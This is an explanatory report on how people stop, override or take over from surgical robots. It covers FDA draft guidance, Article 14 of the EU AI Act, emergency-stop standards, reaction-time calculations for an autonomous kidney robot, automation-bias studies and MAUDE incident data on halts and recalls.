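On 24 September 2026, FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) listed a draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before marketing robotically assisted surgical devices. It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post by Medmarc, which insures device manufacturers. The FDA has since included surgical robots among its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

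*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists the topics of the 50-page draft, which include system stability and latency, the control of instrument motion and position, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. Several of these affect how well a stop works. Latency, the delay between a command and the robot's response, increases the stopping distance. At 20 mm per second, each extra 0.05 seconds adds a millimetre. Position control determines whether a stopped arm holds still or drifts. Labelling and training matter because a nurse has to know that two emergency buttons on the same robot, like those on the da Vinci Si, can do different things.

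It is less clear which semi-autonomous robots the draft covers. *FDA shares draft guidance for cardiovascular surgical robots* (Fornell, 2026) describes it as covering robotic systems of all types. But according to Medmarc's more detailed account, the draft excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the room, although the FDA considers some of its recommendations potentially relevant to them. Medmarc's account is probably the better guide because it specifies the exclusions.

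Even on that account, it is unclear whether the draft covers a robot like the TSolution One. The draft applies to systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner, and a surgeon does supervise the milling. But it also describes the devices as teleoperated, meaning that a surgeon moves the instruments from a console, and nobody steers the TSolution One's cutter this way. The draft may therefore apply least clearly to the robots for which a stop matters most.

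The FDA's other descriptions of surgical robots are also inconsistent. Its page for the public, *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, says that a robotically assisted device "is not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. But in slides for a military health meeting, the FDA cites surgical robots with autonomous assistance as an example of autonomous devices, which it defines as able to perform certain tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention".

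### Objections to the draft

Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices and align the draft with its other guidance, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The groups also raised questions about animal testing and how the FDA would evaluate simulations. In a letter dated 23 November 2026 and listed by Targeted News Service, the device manufacturers' association AdvaMed asked for guidance that is more risk-based and less prescriptive.

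There is a fairly good case for less prescriptive stop requirements, because a single rule, such as always cutting the power, would suit some tasks and endanger patients in others. Risk-based guidance would let each manufacturer choose the stop that does the least harm on its own machine.

The drawback is that manufacturers choose differently, so in an emergency a nurse who works with both a Mako and a da Vinci Si has to remember what each robot's stop does. As a compromise, the FDA could leave the mechanism to the manufacturer but ask for a standard label on each button stating what happens to the arm, the grip and the energy.

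### The workshop on autonomous robots

The FDA covered the robots that its draft leaves out at a separate public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its aim, according to FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), was to deepen the agency's understanding of users' experience and support the evaluation of benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, the main technical considerations and future policy among the planned topics. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, and that advances in several fields have sped up the development of autonomous capabilities.

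The FDA was still consulting on what to call these capabilities, so it is probably some way from deciding when a person must be able to intervene. Until it does, manufacturers of semi-autonomous robots have to justify their stop and takeover controls to the agency case by case.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) is the only one of these laws written to address decisions made by machines. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A medical device that relies on AI is high-risk if an outside body has to certify it, as is generally required for surgical robots. The Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to act. It would probably cover a robot whose software finds the edge of a tumour, but it may not cover one that mills to a fixed plan using rules that people wrote.

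The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for problems and guard against trusting it too readily. They must also be able to decide, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

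The Act's reference to a safe state improves on a bare requirement for a stop button, because a halt that drops the arm onto the bowel would not comply. But the Act does not define a safe state, and for a surgical robot, what counts as safe changes from minute to minute. Engineers will have to get the details from technical standards or from the manufacturer's own analysis of each phase of the operation.

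Article 14 may also affect safety bypasses. If an AI system's output is a warning or a boundary that the instrument must not cross, a person's power to disregard that output amounts to a bypass. A manufacturer that wanted to limit bypasses would have to reconcile the limit with this power. Article 14 requires the power only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the manufacturer would have some room to argue that a boundary around a major artery should be hard to cross.

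The Act also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This supports limiting who supervises the robot, but it does not bar other staff from pressing a stop button.

For AI in medical devices, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028. They may change again before then, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would not apply to them directly. The medical-device rules would have to introduce the article's requirements instead.

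### Rate limits and expiry

None of these texts proposes a maximum number of overrides or a time limit for each one, and some rule out such limits for emergency stops.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | A cap on stops | Automatic expiry of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive | Binding in the EU | Ruled out for emergency stops | Ruled out for emergency stops |
| ISO 13850 | Voluntary | Ruled out for emergency stops | Ruled out for emergency stops |
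| IEC 60601-1 | Voluntary | Not addressed in its emergency-stop clause | Ruled out for emergency stops |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Voluntary, with a revision in draft | No clause or annex devoted to it | No clause or annex devoted to it |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Guidance only | Cannot impose one | Cannot impose one |
| FDA guidance on surgical robots | Draft, and not binding even when final | Not among its reported topics | Not among its reported topics |
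| AI Act, Article 14 | Due to apply to medical devices from August 2028 | Not mentioned, but hard to reconcile with a duty to let people interrupt the system | Not mentioned |

The machinery rules on emergency stops do not cover takeovers or orders to continue past an alarm. A manufacturer could therefore make a safety bypass expire after 30 seconds, or allow only two per operation, without breaching ISO 13850. It would have to justify either limit from its own risk analysis.

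## How long does a person have to step in?

The intervention window is the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the last moment when stopping the robot can still prevent harm. When a robot is cutting towards something it must not touch, the length of the window depends mostly on how fast the tool is moving and how far it has to go.

The tool keeps moving while a person notices the problem and operates the control, and while the system carries out the command. It then needs some distance to brake:

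Distance before standstill = speed × (time to notice + time to act + system delay) + braking distance

The stop works only if this distance is smaller than the safety margin, which is the gap between the tool and the tissue it must not reach. The stopping-distance annex of IEC 80601-2-77 deals with the machine's share of the sum. The person's share is usually much larger, and the same formula gives the time they have:

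Time to notice and act = (safety margin − braking distance) ÷ speed − system delay

### The kidney robot's three seconds

The Johns Hopkins kidney robot is a useful example because Kilmer and colleagues published both its cutting speed and its margin. The robot first cuts a ring about 10 mm deep around the tumour, then lifts the tumour with its suction cup and cuts underneath in slices 3 mm apart. Before each cut, the camera takes a new picture of the kidney's surface. A neural network uses the picture to estimate where the tumour, margin and healthy kidney are, and the software plans the next cut from that estimate. The aim is to leave 6 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour.

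The robot has four layers of protection: plan approval, the supervisor's halt, the assistant's controls and a speed limit. Kilmer and colleagues consider plan approval the main safeguard against a wrong cut. The supervisor's halt does not wait for the planning software to finish its step. Software limits the arm to 2 mm per second in tissue, 5 mm per second near it and 60 mm per second in free space.

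At 2 mm per second, the needle takes three seconds to cross a 6 mm margin, which Kilmer and colleagues describe as the supervisor's response window. This is close to a best case because it assumes that the needle starts at the outer edge of the margin and that the supervisor sees the error immediately. A needle that turned towards the tumour at the average closest approach of 2.2 mm would reach it in 1.1 seconds. The network's estimate of the margin was also wrong by about 2 mm on average, a distance the needle covers in about one second.

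The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the needle heads straight for the tumour. Normally the needle runs alongside it. If the needle drifted inwards at 30 degrees, it would approach the tumour at half its speed, and the three seconds would become six. But a gradual drift is also harder to see.

The supervisor cannot use the camera during a cut because it is mounted on the cutting arm, which has to change position between imaging and cutting. The software therefore does not update its estimate of the tumour until the cut is over.

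### What happens at twice the speed

Suppose that the supervisor takes 1 second to notice an error and 0.75 seconds to act. Neither figure was measured, and 0.75 seconds may be too short, because the supervisor stops this robot by shutting down a computer program rather than by pressing a large button. The system delay is 0.002 seconds. For braking, assume that the arm travels as far as it would in 0.075 seconds at full speed, which is roughly how far the ARTS research platform travelled in its stopping tests.

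At 2 mm per second, the needle travels 2 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.002) + 0.15 ≈ 3.7 mm before it stops. The table gives the distances for other speeds.

| Cutting speed | Time to cross 6 mm | Distance before standstill | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm per second | 6 seconds | 1.8 mm | 4.2 mm |
| 2 mm per second | 3 seconds | 3.7 mm | 2.3 mm |
| 3 mm per second | 2 seconds | 5.5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 4 mm per second | 1.5 seconds | 7.3 mm | None; the needle is 1.3 mm into the tumour |

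Above about 3.3 mm per second, a supervisor with these reaction times cannot stop the needle before it reaches the tumour, however attentive they are. A better button that halved the time to act would help a little. At 4 mm per second, the needle would then stop 0.2 mm short of the tumour.

A slow reaction can be as dangerous as a fast needle. If the supervisor takes 2.5 seconds to notice, the needle reaches the tumour even at 2 mm per second. If the margin is really 2.2 mm, the original supervisor is also too slow unless the robot cuts at 1.2 mm per second or less. A designer who relies on a person to stop the robot should therefore set its speed for the slowest expected reaction and the narrowest gap, rather than the averages.

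In free space, the arm would travel about 11 cm before the same supervisor could stop it. A person can't effectively protect against a collision at that speed, and the kidney robot instead has software that checks the distances between the arms, the camera and the tools.

The current stays on for longer still, because the assistant has to notice the problem, or hear about it, before pulling the cable.

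### Noticing is harder than pressing

The formula counts noticing as a delay, but a person may not notice at all. The only emergency halt in the kidney trials came when the needle got too close to the suction cup, and the supervisor could see both. In the three operations that ended in a puncture, the supervisor may have had nothing to see, because tissue hides more of the tumour as the cuts go deeper. When an error can't be seen, the supervisor has no time to step in, and a faster stop would not change that.

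Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, can also make people miss errors that they could see. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons, warns that this bias can lead a surgeon to passively accept a wrong recommendation.

In an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* and summarised in STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), Morais and colleagues showed 19 surgeons still frames from robotic gallbladder operations, 20 in all, with overlays suggesting where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, which the surgeons were asked to judge as if they were AI suggestions, and some were wrong. The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong suggestions (61%) and 77% of the correct ones, so whether a suggestion was right made surprisingly little difference to whether they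 took it.

This experiment provides limited evidence about how well surgeons would stop a moving robot. A still frame has no motion, bleeding or stretching tissue to warn the surgeon, and a wrong answer harms no patient. On the other hand, the surgeons had to make a decision about every frame, whereas nobody prompts a supervisor in the middle of a cut. Surgeons might do better or worse with a real robot. The experiment also did not measure reaction times, so it provides no number for the formula.

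The overlay result is much more relevant to approving a plan, since that also means judging a line drawn on a picture. Suppose that one plan in ten is wrong, and that supervisors judge plans as accurately as these surgeons judged overlays. They would approve 61% of the wrong plans and 77% of the correct ones, which would reduce the share of wrong plans only from 10% to 8%.

A surgeon who accepts a wrong suggestion might have chosen the same place unaided, so acceptance does not prove that the suggestion caused the mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment that distinguishes between these possibilities. 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI advice. The rate of automation bias was 7%, counting only cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. This is far below 61%, but the two figures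 measure different things.

Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among the pathologists, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Pathologists who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a supervisor's confidence is probably a poor guide to whether they have checked the plan properly.

Checking a robot's estimate of position is also hard. Cho and colleagues describe their own spine surgery experiment, in which people judged how well a robot's three-dimensional map lined up with a flat X-ray image. Participants could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to verify the alignment.

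Experienced operators can be slower to step in than novices. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched a mobile robot and stepped in when they thought it was failing. Novices did so significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who knew the robot and gave it more time to recover. Waiting is sensible if the robot is only stuck near a wall, but the kidney robot would move another 2 mm with every extra second.

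### Taking over is slower than stopping

Taking over from the robot is more demanding for the surgeon than stopping it and so takes longer, but no one seems to have published takeover times for a surgical task. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, by Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, comes close because it used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the surgical robot, but its participants took over a car.

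The best available figures therefore come from driving. According to *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2020), drivers typically need between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when the situation is not critical. EE World Online describes a study of non-critical takeovers by Eriksson and Stanton, in which 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task.

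The kidney robot's needle would travel 3.8 mm in 1.9 seconds and 51 mm in 25.7 seconds. Surgeons may be faster or slower than drivers, but 25.7 seconds is nearly nine times the three-second window. A takeover is therefore a poor first response to a wrong cut. The robot should stop first and hand over control once it is still. The surgeon then has as long as the patient can wait, which may not be long if the patient is bleeding.

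A warning helps only if it comes early enough. In the pilot study behind the 2020 paper, an alarm sounded two seconds before the car handed control to each of seven drivers (Takács, 2020, accompanying slides). That is barely longer than the fastest typical takeover time.

Some failures come with no warning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* argues that for these failures, researchers should measure how close the car was to leaving its lane when the driver took over, not just the driver's reaction time. The same reasoning applies to surgery. A one-second reaction is fast enough if the tumour is 6 mm away but too slow if it is 1 mm away, so a trial of a surgical robot should report how many millimetres were left when the robot stopped.

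People can also be wrong about whether they reacted in time. In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, a red display shortened drivers' reactions by 0.42 seconds on average, which would save 0.8 mm on the kidney robot. But the time allowed was short, and the automation stepped in during most of the takeovers, though most participants believed they had managed by themselves. If a surgical robot has automatic stops as well as manual ones, its log should record which came first, or the team may overestimate its own reactions.

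MammoBot, a prototype medical robot from the University of York, shows how designers can depend less on timing. It supports patients with limited upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, when radiation keeps staff from doing so. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or a misunderstanding of what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts.

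The requirements limit what the robot can do. It moves to the next stage only once the patient's posture is right, the system is ready and the radiographer has approved. The patient or the radiographer can halt it by voice, and there are separate hardware stops. When the session ends, the arms soften but keep supporting the patient for the few seconds until staff take over. A slow handover therefore does little harm, because the robot doesn't let go until someone else is holding the patient.

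### Robots that ask for help

Constantly watching a surgical robot is tiring, and the watcher has to predict what it will do next. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) contrasts constant watching with having the robot request human help.

ThriftyDAgger, a robot-learning method from 2021, requests human help when the robot's sensor input is unlike its training examples or when it estimates that the robot is unlikely to complete the task. To detect unfamiliar input, it trains several copies of the control program and measures how much they disagree. The user sets how much help they are willing to give, and the method adjusts its thresholds to match. This setting limits only the robot's requests, so the person can still step in without one.

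Most earlier work of this kind used simulated tasks and simulated supervisors. The 2025 study tried the idea with real people stepping in while a da Vinci research robot handled deformable tissue. Cho and colleagues describe a similar 2018 strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot. The strategy shifted control between surgeon and machine according to the system's confidence and took less of the operator's time than manual control. Kilmer and colleagues suggest that their network's uncertainty could trigger a new plan automatically.

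A robot can signal for help only if its data give some indication that it needs it. The failed kidney operations relied on a single picture and on the assumption that the tumour would keep its shape and move rigidly with the suction cup. The tissue stretched instead. Without a new picture, the robot would have had little data for estimating its uncertainty, and it would probably have cut into the tumour without signalling for help.

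Setting the robot to ask more often may lead surgeons to ignore its requests. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, warns that this can happen with repeated alerts of little value. Asking too rarely is worse because, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, fewer interventions may save effort, but withholding help that a robot needs can undermine safety.

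The request must also arrive in time. If a surgeon needs 10 seconds to take over, a robot cutting at 2 mm per second would have to send the request 20 mm before the danger, which is more than three times the kidney robot's whole margin. It makes more sense for the robot to send the request between cuts, or to stop before sending it.

### Approval, veto or stop

A designer can let a person intervene before an action, as it starts or once it is under way. If the robot needs approval, it stays still until somebody agrees to the plan. If it has a veto period, it begins without permission but does nothing irreversible for a set time, during which a person can cancel. The kidney robot has no veto period, but a version of it could approach the tissue with the current off. If it started 20 mm away and moved at 5 mm per second, the supervisor would have four seconds to cancel. The end of this period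 is different from the expiry of an override that someone has already made.

| | Approval before the action | Veto period as it starts | Stop once it is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody responds | The robot waits | The robot goes ahead | The robot carries on |
| Time to decide | As long as the patient can wait | Fixed in advance | Whatever the speed and margin allow |
| Errors it can catch | A wrong plan | A wrong plan, or a tool aimed at the wrong place | Visible errors during the action |
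| Errors it tends to miss | Anything that changes after approval | Errors that appear only once cutting begins | Hidden errors and fast ones |

Approval before cutting suits tumour surgery best, because the supervisor can reject a bad cut while the tissue is still intact. The kidney trials offer some support. Supervisors rejected about one plan in five, and all 77 of the cuts they approved spared the tumour. They rejected plans when the software's picture of the kidney clearly differed from the kidney in front of them, so these were probably the easier errors to spot. A harder test would include plans with less obvious errors and count how many the supervisors caught.

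Approval also takes time. Of two operations on phantoms of the same patient's kidney, the one with a single re-plan took just under 10 minutes and the one with eight took nearly 18. The difference is roughly a minute per extra re-plan, although some of that time may have been spent reattaching the suction cup, which failed three times on that patient's phantoms. In a real operation, surgeons usually clamp the kidney's blood supply while they cut, so deliberation would prolong the time the kidney goes without blood. The robot averaged 12 minutes, compared with less than 4 for a surgeon working by hand on the same models.

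A veto period saves that time, but silence counts as consent, so a supervisor who is distracted or trusts the robot too much lets a wrong plan through. Surgeons accepted many wrong suggestions even when asked directly, so a veto period seems acceptable only for actions the team can undo, such as moving the camera.

A stop is still necessary with either method, because tissue can shift or bleed after the supervisor has approved the plan. But it is a weaker second check than it looks if the same person approved the plan a moment earlier. That person expects the needle to follow the planned line, so if the line is wrong and the needle follows it exactly, the needle will appear to be working properly.

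## What do incident reports show about stops during operations?

Trials on gel can show how fast a robot stops, but not how often robots stop in real operations or what happens to the patients. The main public evidence on this comes from MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's database of reports about problems with medical devices. Researchers have used it to count cases in which robots halted by themselves, but it provides very little information about people halting them.

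### Who files the reports

Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report to MAUDE, while doctors, nurses and patients can choose to. Each report names the device and the date, classifies the event as a malfunction, injury, death or "other", and briefly describes what happened. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used software to pick out the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. Manufacturers and distributors had filed about 98% of them, so MAUDE's accounts of stops are usually the company's version of events.

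About 46% of the reports do not name the type of surgery, and most reports of deaths contain little or no information on the cause. Many incidents never reach MAUDE, especially those involving staff mistakes rather than faulty devices. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. The number of operations they used to calculate those rates may also be too high, because it came from the manufacturer's reports and investor presentations.

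If a surgeon presses the emergency stop in time and the robot halts as designed, there may be no injury or malfunction to report. So MAUDE probably contains a larger share of the stops that went wrong than of the stops that prevented harm.

The counts also depend on reporting habits. In 2013, the FDA received 4,124 malfunction reports on surgical robots, more than half of the 14-year total. In 2012, the manufacturer had changed how it reported broken instrument cables, and the safety of robotic surgery was in the news in early 2013. So the jump doesn't show that the robots had become less reliable.

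### The record from 2000 to 2013

Alemzadeh and colleagues found 10,624 incident reports from a period in which US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Many of the deaths may have had little to do with the robot. The people who filed the reports attributed half of the 86 deaths reported up to 2012 to the inherent risks of surgery.

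The most useful reports for studying stops are the 536 about system errors, in which the robot detected a fault and halted in a recoverable or non-recoverable state. Surgical teams restarted the robot in 231 of these cases, converted to another technique in 330 and postponed the operation in 133. These figures total more than 536, so some teams must have taken more than one of these steps. Reporters classified 468 of the 536 as "other", and a search for malfunctions alone would have found 44.

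The figures for unintended motion are less useful because they do not show how often an arm moved by itself. The category "unintended operation of instruments" includes movements that the surgeon had not commanded or could not stop, but also instruments that the robot failed to recognise and jaws that would not open. The study's abstract puts this category at 8.6% of all reports, but its table lists 1,078 reports, or 10.1%. The abstract may have used the wrong percentage, since the table also shows that 8.6% of those 1,078 cases ended in conversion. The 1,078 reports include 52 injuries and two deaths.

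### A heart operation in 2008

In one case, a fault and the team's response to it together led to an injury. *Safety Implications of Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the report, MAUDE number 2240665.

In July 2008, a team was using a da Vinci S to bring a new blood supply to a patient's heart from two arteries in the chest. The robot halted with an error that meant its parts could no longer communicate reliably. With help from Intuitive Surgical, the team powered the robot down to clear the fault and carried on. When the error came back, the team disabled the camera arm and moved the camera by hand for five to six hours.

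Then the chest lost the carbon dioxide that was keeping it inflated. The heart pushed against the camera twice, and the camera tore the right ventricle. The team opened the chest, stitched the tears and finished the planned operation, which took 14 hours in all. Afterwards the patient could not come off the breathing tube and needed a tracheostomy.

Intuitive Surgical traced the error to the camera arm's electronics and replaced them. Alemzadeh and colleagues also point to other causes. The console gave the surgeon too little information about the fault, nothing restricted moving the camera by hand, and a tired team may have converted much too late. Alemzadeh and colleagues worked only from the written report, so some of this is conjecture. They recommend that the robot track how long people have been moving its arms by hand and warn them.

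This patient was injured hours after the robot halted, not by the halt itself. By then, the team had restarted the robot once and taken over the camera themselves. A warning after the first hour of holding the camera might have helped, but limiting how often the team could stop the robot would not have.

### How much goes unreported

Comparing MAUDE with hospitals' own records gives a rough idea of what it misses. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 630 conversions due to malfunctions in 1.745 million operations:

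630 ÷ 1,745,000 ≈ 0.04%

In studies published by individual hospitals, the average conversion rate was 0.9%, about 25 times the rate in MAUDE. Taken at face value, this means that roughly 24 of every 25 such conversions were missing from MAUDE.

The true gap is probably smaller, because the 0.9% appears to be a simple average in which a hospital with 223 operations counts as much as a group of 11 institutions with 8,240. The hospital also had the highest rate, with six conversions (2.7%), while the group had ten (0.1%). Together, five of the series that Alemzadeh and colleagues listed in 2013 reported 25 conversions in 11,010 operations, or about 0.2%. At that rate, about five in six conversions were missing from MAUDE.

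More recent figures are lower still. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations and found that malfunctions led to conversion in 0.09% of them. Malfunctions of any kind occurred in 1.0% of operations and caused injuries in 0.01%. The studies average more than 130,000 operations each, far more than a single hospital performs, so some must draw on large databases that may have gaps of their own.

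Intuitive Surgical also keeps its own records, which do not depend on anyone filing a report. Paciotti used them to study all 1,835,192 operations performed with the da Vinci X and Xi worldwide in 2022. According to Pham (2025), in *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety*, surgeons converted 0.05% of these operations and abandoned 0.07%.

The latest large analysis of MAUDE gives lower figures for both conversions and abandoned procedures. In *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, Hsieh and Huang (2025) found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, when surgeons performed an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. Conversions were reported in 0.02% of operations and abandoned procedures in 0.002%. If the definitions match, MAUDE now includes reports of just under half of conversions but only about one in 33 abandoned operations. The definitions may differ,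 for instance if Intuitive Surgical also counts operations that a team called off before the first incision.

| Source | Operations | Conversions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital series, simple average | Not pooled | 90 |
| Five of those series combined | 11,010 | 23 |
| Paciotti and colleagues' pooled studies | 3.3 million | 9 |
| Intuitive Surgical's records, 2022 | 1.8 million | 5 |
| MAUDE, 2000–2013 | 1.7 million | 4 |
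| MAUDE, 2015–2025 | 15.9 million | 2 |

The rate may have fallen between the two MAUDE periods because robots improved and surgeons gained experience. But Hsieh and Huang seem to have divided by the number of operations worldwide, whereas Alemzadeh and colleagues used only US operations, and this difference alone would lower the later rate.

Hsieh and Huang also found that conversion was 9.4 times as likely with the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, as with the X and Xi. Abandoning the operation was 16 times as likely. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the robot, because surgeons use the SP for different operations and may be quicker to report problems with a less familiar machine.

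### Robots that stop without good cause

A robot may stop on its own in response to real danger, or because of a bad sensor, a software error or a power cut. The public reports contain many stops caused by such failures.

The most common error in the da Vinci reports up to 2012 was a mismatch between the two sensors that measure a joint's position. The nine error codes for it, all recoverable, appear 213 times in the list by Alemzadeh and colleagues. Stopping is reasonable because the mismatch doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but the arm may have been in the correct position in many of these cases. Software has also caused needless halts. In 2008, Intuitive Surgical recalled 159 robots because software errors could lock them during an operation.

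Newer robots seem to halt more often. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci*, a review of urological surgery, cites a study in which Medtronic's Hugo robot had technical failures in 14% of operations, compared with 0.5% for the da Vinci. In another study, the Hugo malfunctioned 20 times and the da Vinci four times. Half of the Hugo's malfunctions took more than five minutes to resolve. Reportedly, none of these failures harmed a patient. A software update in March 2024 dealt with many of the Hugo's false alarms and collision errors.

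One hospital's experience suggests that such problems cluster in the earliest operations. *Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy Performed with the Novel Surgical Robotic Platform Hugo™ RAS* reports 17 errors in 132 operations, with eight in the first nine operations. One error forced a full restart, and that operation took more than six hours.

*Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* (Abendstein, Prugger and colleagues, 2024) defines a malfunction as a halt, which few studies do. The Senhance robot stopped the surgery in 10 of 295 operations (3.4%), though the abstract gives 12 (4.1%). The surgeons converted three operations, two because of difficult anatomy and one because of a bladder injury, so it seems none of the halts forced a conversion.

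Most surgical teams continue with the robot after a fault. Urology Times' *Robot failure during radical prostatectomies extremely rare* lists 124 recoverable failures and only 20 critical ones from an early survey of high-volume centres. In Intuitive Surgical's 2022 records, 2.45% of operations had at least one fault message, but surgeons abandoned or converted only 0.12% of all operations. Even if faults caused all of those, teams still used the robot to finish about 95% of the operations with a message, though not every message means that the robot halted.

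### Power failures on the da Vinci 5

A power failure stops the robot regardless of what the instruments are doing. *Citizen Petition* (2026) asks the FDA to seek a recall of the da Vinci 5 for this reason. The petitioners found 50 MAUDE reports on this model that the FDA had received since the start of 2025, and judged that at least 17, and possibly 35, involved the power problem. They chose their examples to argue for a recall, so the examples show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often.

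In one report, a surgeon was removing lymph nodes beside large blood vessels in the chest when the robot gave a warning that it was about to shut down. The screens went black and the arms froze, and the team could not remove them. The robot restarted and the surgeon finished the operation. In another report, the power went out while a needle-holding instrument was in the patient's abdominal wall. When the picture came back, it was upside down, and the surgeon could not control the arms at first. Neither patient was injured.

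On the da Vinci 5, the pump that inflates the abdomen with gas shares the main tower's power, so a power cut can stop both the pump and the camera. The abdomen may then collapse around instruments that nobody can see, and holding the arms still is no longer clearly safe. The petitioners estimate that a restart takes 2 to 30 minutes, but acknowledge that there is little data.

In December 2024, Intuitive Surgical had warned customers about power fluctuations and advised them to unplug some components daily, reset circuit breakers or buy external backup power supplies. The petitioners argue, fairly convincingly, that a robot should not depend on every hospital following this advice correctly.

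### Stops that failed

Stops can also fail. In 2012, Intuitive Surgical recalled 1,966 da Vinci robots because an arm's brake might let the arm sink under gravity in some power-off conditions. Someone who cut the power to keep an arm from moving could therefore have caused it to move.

The Robot Report describes a recall of the Senhance over a camera holder that kept rotating in one direction after the surgeon disengaged the controls. Surgeons ordinarily stop such a robot by releasing the controls, but here that failed. The remaining safeguard was the emergency stop, which would work only if somebody noticed the rotation. The manufacturer knew of no harm to patients, but the FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category.

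Energy delivery may also continue after a stop. In one of the da Vinci 5 reports, the system shut down while the surgeon was applying current. The current reportedly continued for two to three seconds after the surgeon lifted their foot from the pedal, but it did not injure the patient. Intuitive Surgical did not reproduce the problem when it tested the returned part, and a second account of the same event mentions only that the sound of the current stopped at the first restart, so it is uncertain whether the current continued, or for how long.

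Surgical robots sometimes fail to stop when they should. A recall in December 2025 covered a robot whose outdated display software could leave the surgeon without a picture. The robot would not register a fault, so the instruments would remain active while the surgeon could not see them.

### Robots that follow a plan

The large studies of MAUDE deal mainly with the da Vinci and do not cover the AquaBeam waterjet. Evidence on bone surgery is limited. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failures during the operation made up 304 of them (55.7%). The study tracks delays and conversions to manual technique, but neither shows whether the robot or a person stopped the work.

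In July 2026, DePuy Synthes told hospitals to stop using and quarantine 29 of its VELYS robots, which help surgeons prepare bone for implants. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Velys Enabling Tech RoboticAssist Station* (2026), a software problem might make the arm move unintentionally while the surgeon was preparing bone or positioning an instrument. Quarantining the robots was sensible because a surgeon watching for the movement would have little time to press a stop button.

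A stop helps even less when the robot goes to the wrong place without any sign of trouble. In 2019, Zimmer Biomet warned of a problem with its ROSA Brain robot, which guides a neurosurgeon's instruments along a planned path. Crowe (2019) explains in *Zimmer Biomet brain surgery robot has a software issue* that a certain sequence of steps could produce a mismatch between the mark on the patient's scalp and the path of the instrument. A surgeon might catch this by comparing the two before starting, but probably not by watching the instrument move.

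### The missing count of human stops

No public source appears to report how often people press the emergency stop on surgical robots in hospitals or take over from a robot that is working by itself. Researchers recorded the halts in the kidney trials, but those trials took place in a laboratory.

MAUDE is poorly suited to counting emergency stop presses. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts MAUDE reports using an international coding system with 27 main categories of device problem. These categories describe what went wrong with the device, so a deliberate press of a working button does not naturally fit any of them. A report's written account might mention a press, but only if something else had gone wrong.

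Accidental presses of the stop button are just as hard to find. Neither the study by Alemzadeh and colleagues nor the later analysis by Hsieh and Huang reports a figure for them. They may not be rare, though, because a team that pressed the button by accident and resumed a few seconds later would have little reason to tell the FDA.

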